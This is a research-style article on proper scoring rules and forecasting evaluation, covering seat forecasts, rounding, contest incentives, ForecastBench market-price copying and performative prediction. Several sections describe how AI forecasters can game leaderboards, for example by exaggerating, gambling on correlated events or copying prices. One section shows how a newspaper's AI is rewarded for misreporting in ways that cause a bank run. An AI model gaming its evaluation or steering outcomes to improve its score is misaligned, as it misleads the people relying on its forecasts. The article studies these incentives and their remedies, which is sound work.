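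The problem with the mixes of wind, solar and hydro also arises when three parties compete for three seats in a parliament. Suppose one forecaster considers the results (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) equally likely, and another considers (0, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) equally likely. They give identical forecasts for each party, so both get a CRPS of 1.33, summed over the parties, whichever of the six results occurs. The energy score distinguishes them. If the first forecaster is right, their expected energy score is 0.82 and the other's is 1.07, where lower is better.

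Scoring the parties in sequence distinguishes the two forecasters. The scorer grades the forecast for the first party, then the forecast for the second party given the number of seats the first actually won, and so on. The last party needs no score because the total fixes its seats. If the first party wins nothing, one forecaster is then certain that the second party has one seat, and the other is certain that it has two. Under the log score, the scores for the steps add up to the score for the complete result. Asking about coalitions as well doesn't help when there are three parties, because any two of them hold the seats the third doesn't, so a forecast for the pair adds nothing to the forecast for the third. With four or more parties, it can help.

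Scoring a national election constituency by constituency has the same weakness. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) examines a forecast, made for the polling company Survation, that used a large survey to estimate the vote in each of Great Britain's 632 constituencies. The forecast named the right winner in 83.8% of them and had an average many-option Brier score of 0.243. But suppose two forecasters both give Labour an even chance in every constituency. One assumes the results are independent, which means Labour will almost certainly win between 270 and 360 seats. The other assumes one national swing decides them all, which means Labour will win either none or all 632. Both forecasters get the same Brier score in every constituency.

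Survation's forecast went wrong in roughly this way, giving Labour a 95% interval of 439 to 500 seats when it won 411. Hanretty's preliminary diagnosis is that the model overestimated Labour's national vote, putting it at 40.7% when it was 34.7%, which pushed its forecasts in the same direction almost everywhere. A score for the seat totals, or better still for the whole vector of seats, would directly test whether a forecaster had allowed for such an error.

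### Treating whole numbers as continuous

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, forecasters report a density, a curve whose height shows how concentrated the probability is around each value. The log score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. This score stops measuring forecasting skill when outcomes must be whole numbers. A number of seats, for example, can never fall between four and five, so a forecaster can raise their score without risk by moving all the probability from the gaps into a narrow spike at each whole number.

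If a forecaster believes that a party has probability p of winning four seats, and spreads that probability evenly over a spike of width w, the height there is p/w and the score is

log p + log(1/w).

Halving the width of every spike adds 0.69 nats to the score, whatever the outcome. Narrowing the spikes from a width of one to 0.001 adds 6.9 nats. There is no best report, because narrower spikes always score higher.

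In the Metaculus discussion thread *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, the forecaster jkraybill imagined a question whose answer had to be 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely, but which the site ran as continuous, dividing the range into 200 steps. jkraybill asked whether putting a third of the probability into one step at each whole number, and the smallest amount allowed everywhere else, would maximize the score. Someone replied that it would.

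Each spike would be about 67 times as high as a flat forecast, which is worth 4.2 nats. Another forecaster might know that the answer will be 1 but spread the probability evenly from 0.75 to 1.25, as someone might if they thought the question was continuous. That curve is only four times as high as a flat one, which is worth 1.4 nats. The forecaster with the spikes scores much higher, despite having no idea which whole number is right.

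Capping the height of the density limits the gain but doesn't remove it. Metaculus caps densities at about 35, which still allows a gain of up to 3.6 nats over a flat forecast. Scoring the probability given to each number instead of a density solves the problem, and Metaculus now does this for whole-number questions. The CRPS and the energy score avoid the problem because they depend on distances. Narrowing a spike brings the forecast slightly closer to the whole number, but the gain from narrowing it further shrinks to zero, and the best report is the true probability of each number.

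### A single guess in whole seats

News reports usually give one number per party. Suppose a forecaster's expected seats in a ten-seat parliament are (4.6, 3.7, 1.7). If the contest allows fractions, these means are the best report under squared loss. If it requires whole numbers, rounding each mean separately gives (5, 4, 2), which adds up to eleven seats instead of ten.

A report's expected squared loss is its squared distance from the means plus a fixed amount due to the election's uncertainty. The best permitted report is therefore the whole-number division of ten seats closest to the means. Here that is (4, 4, 2), at a squared distance of 0.54, compared with 0.74 for (5, 4, 1) or (5, 3, 2). *Optimal rounding under integer constraints* (2015) shows that the largest-remainder method, a way of allotting actual seats, always gives the closest division. Each party gets the whole part of its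 number, here (4, 3, 1), and the leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions. As *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) recounts, Alexander Hamilton proposed the method in 1792, and the US House of Representatives used it from 1852 to 1900.

A reader can't recover the forecaster's belief from the report (4, 4, 2), even though the forecaster isn't being dishonest. The report shows the first two parties tied, although the forecaster expects them to finish almost a seat apart. The best whole-number report can even be a result that the forecaster considers impossible. If a forecaster believes two parties will split ten seats (6, 4) with probability 0.6 and (3, 7) with probability 0.4, the means are (4.8, 5.2), and the whole-number report with the lowest expected squared loss is (5, 5).

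The best guess is different under other scores. If a contest rewards only an exactly correct result, the best guess is the most likely result. If each seat in the first example is an independent draw, the most likely result is (5, 4, 1), with a probability of 8.3%, ahead of (4, 4, 2) with 7.6%. If each party's guess is scored by absolute error, the best guess is that party's median, but the medians need not add up to the total number of seats. When Hanretty reran the Survation model with the true national vote shares, the parties' average seats added up to 632, apart from rounding, but their medians added up to 630.

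Earthquake researchers often use a loss made for counts, the Poisson score. If the report is x and the count is y, the loss is

x − y·log x.

When the expected count is μ, the expected Poisson loss from reporting x is x − μ·log x, which is lowest at x = μ. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, stress that this holds whether or not the counts follow a Poisson distribution. They compared five models of earthquakes in Italy. One called LM had the best squared loss, while an average of several models had the best Poisson score, 2.69 against 2.71 for LM. When reports must add up to a fixed total, the sum of the x terms is constant, so the Poisson score ranks forecasts in the same order as the Kullback-Leibler loss for shares.

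When fractions are allowed, the best report under both losses is therefore the mean. When reports must be whole numbers of seats, the best reports can differ sharply. With means of (9.4, 0.3, 0.3), the best report is (10, 0, 0) under squared loss but (8, 1, 1) under the Poisson score, because reporting zero for a party that then wins a seat gives an infinite Poisson loss.

The choice of measure can change how forecasts rank. *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* ranks 17 seat forecasts for Britain's 2024 election in several ways. The New Statesman's forecast had the smallest error on the parties' seat totals. YouGov's came fourth on that measure but named the right winner in the most constituencies, 573 against the New Statesman's 551. The two measures reward different forecasts. If a party has a 30% chance in each of 100 constituencies, its expected total is 30 seats, but a forecaster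 who wants to name the most winners correctly will give it none.

The seat-total measure was the root mean squared error over parties. For a single election, taking the root changes the best report, much as it does for the Brier Index on a single question. In the example with two possible splits, the forecaster's best report becomes (6, 4), the more likely split, even if the contest accepts fractions.

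### Round percentages and clipped reports

Probabilities often have to be round numbers as well. Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, and many people report whole percentages. A forecast made of 100 simulations can also give only whole percentages, since any event occurs in a whole number of them.

Rounding to the nearest percent makes little difference for most beliefs. It adds at most 0.000025 to the expected Brier loss and, near even odds, at most 0.00005 nats to the expected log loss. The two scores differ more near zero and one. Reporting 0.01 for a belief of 0.001 raises the expected Brier loss by only about 8%, from 0.0010, but raises the expected log loss by about 85%, from 0.0079. On a set of questions about rare disasters, a minimum report of 1% could hide most of the difference between a forecaster who knows the risk is one in a thousand and one who thinks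 it is one in a hundred.

The best substitute also depends on the score. Under the Brier score, it is always the nearest permitted number, so a forecaster limited to whole percentages should report a belief of 0.1% as 0%. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives the event any chance of happening should never report 0%, so the best report for the same belief is 1%.

Scorers often add their own limit to prevent infinite penalties, and the method they use determines whether the scoring rule stays proper. Some clip the report before calculating the score, replacing anything below 1% with 1% and anything above 99% with 99%. All reports from 0% to 1% then get the same score, so the rule stays proper for yes/no questions but is no longer strictly proper. Others calculate the log score as usual, then raise any score below log 0.01 to that value. This is improper for the same reason as the floor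 in the FluSight contests, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% does best by reporting 0%.

| Limit | Best report for a belief of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Brier score, whole percentages only | 0% |
| Log score, whole percentages only | 1% |
| Log score, report clipped to 1%–99% | Anything from 0% to 1% |
| Log score, no score below log 0.01 | 0% |

The last rule makes 0% the best report for every belief below about 2.7%, even though the floor appears to start at 1%.

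## Does a contest or leaderboard keep the incentive to be honest?

Under a strictly proper score, honest reports earn the best score on average. But a prize for the top scorer depends on rank, so a forecaster may have a better chance of winning it by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. AI leaderboards create the same incentive if developers care mainly about finishing at the top.

### A prize for first place

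Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 0.6 chance of happening. If both report 0.6, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.61 instead, it scores better whenever the event happens, so it wins with probability 0.6. The change adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier loss. The other forecaster can respond with 0.62, and both have a reason to keep raising their reports until they reach 1.

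Adding a question doesn't necessarily make honesty the best strategy. Suppose two independent events each have a 0.6 chance of happening, and a rival honestly reports 0.6 for both. A forecaster who reports 0.59 for both gets the better total score unless both events happen, so it wins with probability 0.64.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. In the one-question example, any bonus for winning, however small, is enough to cause this, because a tiny exaggeration breaks the tie as well as a large one and barely lowers the expected score.

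Extreme reports aren't always the best way to win. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster who moves just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, but one who moves to 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

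Some real contestants have reasoned this way. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who also chose answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than each answer's accuracy.

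Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every outcome competed against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it was honest and 17.3% of the time when it misstated the spread of two forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less in contests with more than about ten questions.

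Another simulation had ten yes/no questions. The forecasters most likely to reach the top five were skilled ones who reported 0% or 100% at random on the question closest to 50%. Skilled forecasters who didn't exaggerate were the least likely to get there, behind even unskilled ones, whose larger errors sometimes happened to improve their scores.

Exaggerated forecasts can occasionally help the people who use them. Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2013 result that, under one common model, the simple average of contest forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. However, they point out that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports.

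### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly best in a contest where the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well. They propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which better scores bring better odds.

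Making each forecaster's odds proportional to its score doesn't work. The scores have to be divided by their total, which depends on the outcome, and this distorts reports much as it does in a skill score. Instead, the lottery borrows an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who compared each forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's. With n forecasters and a score R between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier loss, forecaster i wins with probability

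1/n + (1/n)·(Rᵢ − average R of the others).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with its performance relative to the others. The adjustments cancel out, so the chances always add up to one. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it does best by maximizing its own expected score, which means reporting the probability it believes. This holds even if it thinks the others know more.

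Suppose two forecasters believe 0.8 and 0.9. In an ordinary contest with honest reports, the one that believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. It could raise its chance of winning to 80% by reporting 0.91. In the lottery, its chance is 50.5% if it reports 0.8 and 49.9% if it reports 0.91.

When there are many questions, the organizer can pick one at random and hold the lottery on that question alone. Honesty is then strictly best no matter how the questions are related, but luck mostly determines the winner. With n entrants, no forecaster can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, which is 2% when n is 100.

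Another version makes better use of the questions:

1. Calculate every forecaster's chance on each question from the formula, using a score that always stays below 1.
2. Draw a winner for each question.
3. Give the prize to whoever won the most questions, breaking ties at random.

Honesty is strictly best in this version if forecasters regard the questions as independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one question, or others' reports on it, would not change their beliefs about another. If the outcomes really are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

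The lottery can need a very large number of questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose every event has a 0.6 chance, and one forecaster reports 0.6 while another is always off by 0.14. Ranking them by average Brier score picks the better forecaster with 95% probability after about 130 questions. The lottery needs about 7,000, because the better forecaster has only a 51% chance of winning each question. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can do better than the lottery on a single question with two forecasters.

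The score must also have upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score. The lottery only works if its prize is what forecasters care about. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters will still exaggerate to get a high rank if it brings enough prestige. An AI leaderboard that published its scores beside the lottery result would probably have this problem.

### Sharing the prize

Metaculus divides its prizes among many forecasters. Its peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average of the others' log scores, multiplied by 100. Since March 2024, each forecaster's share has been proportional to the square of their total peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

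Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 prize. The best forecaster averages +40 per question, an equally good one joins halfway through, and a third averages +10. The other two have negative totals. The rule gives the first three about $762, $190 and $48. Metaculus has since stopped paying prizes below $50, so the third would now get nothing. Metaculus also considered using the exponential of the total instead of its square. Its *New Tournament Scoring* explains that, with enough questions, this would give all the money to one person.

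In its FAQ, Metaculus calls the current method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The number of entrants also matters, because peer scores on each question add up to zero. With only two entrants, at most one can have a positive total, and that entrant takes the whole prize. Reporting 0.61 instead of 0.6 then has the same effect as in a winner-take-all contest.

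### Gambling on a shared cause

Many questions about the same period depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about US politics and economics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages its probabilities over both possible winners. A forecaster trying to top the benchmark has a better chance if it picks a winner and treats that result as certain, because a correct guess improves its score on all those questions.

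They illustrate this with coin flips. Either all the coins land heads 2/3 of the time or all land tails 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. Forecasters must submit all their reports in advance, so the honest probability of heads is 1/2 for every flip. The table shows expected log scores per flip, where higher is better.

| Probability of heads reported | Coins favor heads | Coins favor tails | Average |
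|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best score when averaged over the possible biases, but whichever way the coins are biased, one of the gamblers has a higher expected score. With 100 flips, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time, and its chance of winning falls towards zero with more flips. A developer who entered both gamblers would almost always have the winning model.

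Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble like this, partly because their forecasts on related questions aren't very consistent. A leaderboard can still reward unintended gambling. If many models have different biases, the top one is likely to be a model whose overconfidence happened to match events.

One remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Each test needs its own forecasting date and questions, so that the 2024 election is undecided in only one of them. Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when it is closely correlated with others in the same tournament. Lowering the weights limits how much one lucky guess can raise a score, but a guess about the election still affects every question that depends on it.

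### Choosing which questions to answer, and when

Forecasters can also improve their average score by skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question where it believes the probability is between 10% and 90%, even if it knows the exact probability. An honest report on such a question has an expected loss above 0.09, and a report between 30% and 70% makes the average worse however the question resolves.

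ForecastBench limits this by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions, according to Dominus, and it fills in missing forecasts with 0.5. Many platforms for human forecasters let people choose their questions, then compare each person's scores with the crowd's. If the ranking uses the average difference from the crowd, forecasters do best by answering only the questions where they expect an unusually large advantage. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Correcting the crowd improves on its Brier score by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by more than 0.05, so this correction would lower their average advantage.

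Using total scores instead of average scores encourages people to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose two forecasters report 0.4 and 0.8, and a third copies their average, 0.6. If the event happens, the copier's Brier loss is 0.16 and the others' average loss is 0.20. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.40. The copier's loss is 0.04 lower than their average either way.

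Relative scores also discourage cooperation, because a forecaster who shares useful information helps its rivals. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that this was why they commented less. Someone could also submit bad forecasts from extra accounts to make their real account look better.

A platform that scores forecasts every day has to decide what to do when a question resolves early. In 2021, Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen show how this can reward a very large misreport. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a year-long question and can't happen after that. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected loss from reporting q during those two weeks is

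0.1·(1−q)² + 0.9·(2/52)·q²,

which is lowest when q is about 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74%, then switch to zero.

Dividing by the question's full planned length in both cases fixes the problem and makes 10% the best report again. Metaculus does this by counting the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during a forecasting program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against changing the rule. Good Judgment's in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

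Good Judgment Open ran on software from Cultivate Labs, which also built RAND's forecasting platform. RAND has shut that platform down, but its archive still ranks forecasters by relative Brier score.

### Betting returns

Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading on prediction markets as a final test of an AI forecaster. But honest reports don't always earn the highest expected returns.

Suppose two kinds of contract cost 50 cents each, one paying $1 if an event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. A forecaster has $1 and believes the event has a 0.6 chance of happening. If the forecaster reports a probability q, the benchmark spends a fraction q of the money on contracts for the event and the rest on contracts against it.

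| Report | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't | Expected wealth | Expected log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $1.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $1.12 | −0.085 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $0 | $1.20 | minus infinity |

The honest report gives an expected wealth of $1.04, while betting everything on the event gives $1.20. Like expected absolute error, expected wealth is linear in the report q, so the best report is 1 when the belief is above the price and 0 when it is below.

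Scoring the logarithm of wealth makes honesty strictly best again. If the price is m, each dollar becomes q/m if the event happens and (1−q)/(1−m) if it doesn't. For a belief p, expected log wealth is therefore

p·log(q/m) + (1−p)·log((1−q)/(1−m)).

This is the forecaster's expected log score minus that of the market price, so the incentives are the same as under the log score.

The two measures lead to very different results when a forecaster bets repeatedly. After ten independent bets like this one, a forecaster who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of $6.19 but a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. The honest forecaster's expected wealth is $1.48, and it can't go bankrupt.

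Some other measures of returns don't depend on the size of the reported probability. If the benchmark bets a fixed amount according to whether the report is above or below the price, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same return when both are on the same side. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using risk-adjusted returns, as in finance. A common version divides the average profit by its standard deviation. In the example above, that ratio is about 0.2 whether the forecaster stakes 1% of its money or all of it, so for a single bet it doesn't reward choosing the right stake.

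### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows most of its entrants the market price for each market question. In an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on such questions in August 2026, Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted that price would get a Brier Index of 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and an AI system called Cassi scored 76.6.

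Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which had a Brier score of 0.0767. The post says these forecasters lost to the price they were shown, but that price was from ten days earlier and was easier to beat, with a Brier score of 0.0843.

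Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the newer price by enough to pass a test without the correction. If none of the 90 forecasters who weren't clearly worse than the market had a real advantage, about two would still be expected to show such a gap by luck. However, other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so luck is a less convincing explanation than if they had been picked from the results.

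A proper score depends only on the report and the outcome, so it can't be used to tell copying from insight. If the market price is 0.3, a model that copies it gets the same score as a model that reaches 0.3 through its own research. Subtracting the market's score doesn't help, since both models then get zero. Even scoring better than the price in the prompt doesn't prove insight, because a model with internet access could look up the newer price and submit that, which would raise its Brier Index from 70.93 to 72.26.

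Forecasts close to the market price don't prove that a forecaster copied it. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, but the public data don't show how it arrived at them. The superforecasters had the price too, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. In 30 such comparisons, the price improved the score in 29, by a median of about 16 points on the Brier Index. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The score without the price was barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher than the models did even with the price.

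Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions so that people have to form their own view. Hiding forecasts from language models is harder, because they may have seen human forecasts in their training data or may find them through a search. For example, from May 2023 people bet on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasoning. Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the market price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. This measures what a model adds to the market. Testing whether it can forecast without the market requires questions on which nobody has published a forecast.

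## What if the forecast changes the outcome, or the score arrives late?

The proof that a proper score rewards honesty assumes that the report has no effect on the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The proof also assumes that a "yes" and a "no" count equally. Both assumptions can fail. A forecast of a bank failure can prompt depositors to withdraw their money, and a leaderboard can count some outcomes sooner than others.

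### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to "performative utterance", a philosopher's term for speech that is itself an action, such as a promise.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability q that a town will run short of fuel. A higher q makes more drivers fill their tanks, so the chance of a shortage becomes 0.3 + 0.2q. The only report that equals the resulting chance is q = 0.375. Such a report is called a fixed point, and it is the natural standard of honesty here.

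The Brier score pays better for a different report. The expected loss is

(0.3 + 0.2q)(1−q)² + (0.7 − 0.2q)q² = 0.3 − 0.4q + 0.6q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.333. The true chance is then 0.367, so the forecaster has understated it by about three percentage points. The expected Brier loss is still c(1−c) + (q−c)², where c is now the chance after publication. But the report now affects the first term too: a lower report moves c away from one half and makes the outcome easier to predict. Near the fixed point, a small misreport adds almost nothing to the second term, so understating the risk pays. The gain is tiny, from a loss of 0.2344 to 0.2333.

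Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that such cases are normal. Every strictly proper score has situations in which the only fixed point is not the best report. If the influence is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. The reason can be seen by writing c(q) for the chance after a report q, and G for the convex function behind the score. A best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

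q − c(q) = c′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

The left side is the error in the report, and the slope c′ measures how strongly the report influences the outcome. Under the Brier score, G′/G″ is q − ½, so the error equals the influence times the report's distance from ½. In the fuel example, the error is 0.2 × 0.167, or 0.033. A report's distance from ½ is at most ½, so the error never exceeds half the strongest influence.

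Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model in which an event's chance moves part of the way towards the report. The fuel example fits this model, and Chan's formula gives the same best report of one third. Forecasters in this model exaggerate, reporting too high above one half and too low below it. Chan also models forecasts that defeat themselves, such as a confident election forecast that keeps the favorite's supporters at home. If the favorite starts with a 90% chance, publishing 90% would cut it to 64%. The self-consistent report is 78%, but reporting 70% gives the best expected Brier score, even though the true chance is then 83%.

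Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting, with an expected fine that grows with the size of the misreport. Adding these fines to a strictly proper score reduces the incentive to misreport but never removes it. Paying forecasters a flat fee instead of a score, so that only the fine depends on the report, does remove it. But the auditor must then be able to tell how far the report was from the right probability, which the forecaster was hired to provide.

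A forecast can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they give, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. An honest report of 10% has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from reporting 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so the AI has an incentive to cause one.

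### Repairing the score, or the training

For yes/no questions, a designer can shrink the error by choosing a G for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G′ is e^(20q), the ratio is always 1/20, and the best report in the fuel example is 0.3875 when the true chance is 0.3775. The error falls from 0.033 to 0.01, but the penalty for a small misreport is about nine million times larger near 0.9 than near 0.1. Training on this score would barely penalize a model for inaccurate forecasts of unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every score with a comparably tight guarantee, the penalty for misreporting varies exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five outcomes and randomly drawn influences, the distance between the best Brier report and the true probabilities averaged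 0.10.

Boeken and colleagues offer a cleaner repair for forecasts that apply to more than one case. They subtract an estimate of the outcome's own unpredictability from the score, leaving only the forecaster's error. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ that follow the same forecast and have the same chance c, their formula reduces to a loss of

(q − y₁)(q − y₂),

whose expected value is (q − c)². That is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the world more predictable. A hospital that gives many similar patients the same forecast could use this loss. A newspaper forecasting a run on a single bank could not, because it will see only one outcome.

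The training method also affects whether a model learns to exploit its influence. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, compares two kinds of training on live outcomes. One waits for the outcome, then adjusts the report towards whatever would have scored better given that outcome. In the fuel example, this moves the report towards 0.3 + 0.2q on average, and it settles at 0.375. The other tries different reports and reinforces those that scored better, as policy gradients and Q-learning do. Because each report's score includes its effect on the outcome, this method favors 0.333. Training on past questions doesn't reward influence, because no report can change what has already happened.

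Adding an outer layer of selection to training can bring the incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, trained models to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Models trained with ordinary gradient methods did not learn to do this. Models trained with the same loss function under population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst models with copies of the best, often did. Rotating the models through separate copies of the environment stopped this, because no model stayed in place to benefit from its earlier prediction. The same fix did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

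### Forecasts that guide a choice

Many forecasts influence events because someone acts on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The report with the best expected Brier score is exactly 70%, because that is as close to 90% as the forecaster can get without triggering the extra care, which would lower the risk to 20%.

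Sometimes no honest report exists. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 wave is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. These *conditional* forecasts remain correct whatever the officials decide, as long as the forecast affects the wave only through their decision.

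But officials can follow only one policy, so only one of the two forecasts gets a score. In an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a company must choose between two marketing campaigns, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with 25%. It will run the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, because the company runs the first campaign. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the first campaign, the company runs the second and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The forecaster's record looks clean because the false forecast is never tested and the forecast for the second campaign is accurate.

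Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, work out which scores are proper for any given way of choosing. One solution is to choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the choice. Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It divides the Brier loss by 0.9 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. The choice probabilities cancel, so the expected loss is the sum of the losses on both forecasts:

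0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875/0.1) = 0.4375.

Saying 20% for the first campaign now raises this to 0.5275. But the company must sometimes run the campaign it thinks is worse, and a campaign with a 1% chance of being chosen has its loss multiplied by 100. Few people would accept such a lottery for a medical treatment or a war.

If the company always runs the campaign with the higher forecast, no score can strictly reward honesty about the other campaign. But a score can still reward the right choice and an honest forecast for the chosen campaign. If P is the reported chance of success for that campaign, one such score gives 2P − P² for success and −P² for failure. This is the Brier score, written as a reward, plus one point for success. The extra point changes the incentives because the forecaster can affect the chance of success by influencing which campaign runs. The honest forecaster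 expects 0.25 if the company runs the first campaign and 0.0625 if it runs the second, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the company towards the worse campaign.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that scores of this kind amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. In the example, each share pays $1 if the campaign succeeds, and the price starts at zero and rises with each share bought. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 0.5 buys until the next share costs 50 cents, which reveals the belief. Owning shares gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best campaign.

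They also prove that, for projects with more than two possible outcomes, a score that always makes the best recommendation optimal can strictly elicit only the expected value of the recommended option's outcomes. Rewarding the expert for predicting anything else, such as how variable the results will be, would sometimes lead them to recommend an option because its results are easy to predict. Under a plain Brier score, an expert would recommend a certain disaster over a good option with uncertain results. Boeken and colleagues show that this limit can be avoided if the decision maker knows that the options differ in expected value by at least some minimum. The decision maker can then add a strictly proper score to the shares, scaled down so that it never outweighs that difference.

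### Making forecasters compete

Shares require the decision maker to put a number on how good each outcome was. Hudson argues that this is often difficult, especially for powerful AI systems, and proposes making forecasters compete instead. Each forecaster's score is relative to the average of the others, as in Metaculus' peer score. Steering the decision towards a more predictable option raises everyone's raw score equally, so nobody gains from it.

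The decision maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. A workable rule is to judge each option by the most favorable forecast anyone gives it. Suppose one forecaster gives the first marketing campaign 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%. The company still runs the first campaign, and the liar's expected Brier loss is 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster's. If the liar instead exaggerates the second campaign's chances at 60%, the company runs that one, but the liar's expected loss is 0.12 worse. If both forecasters give the first campaign 20%, either can gain by switching to the honest 50%.

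Hudson proves that, when the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker gets the best option in every equilibrium. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum type can achieve that. Shared knowledge is a strong assumption, since people usually consult several forecasters because each knows different things.

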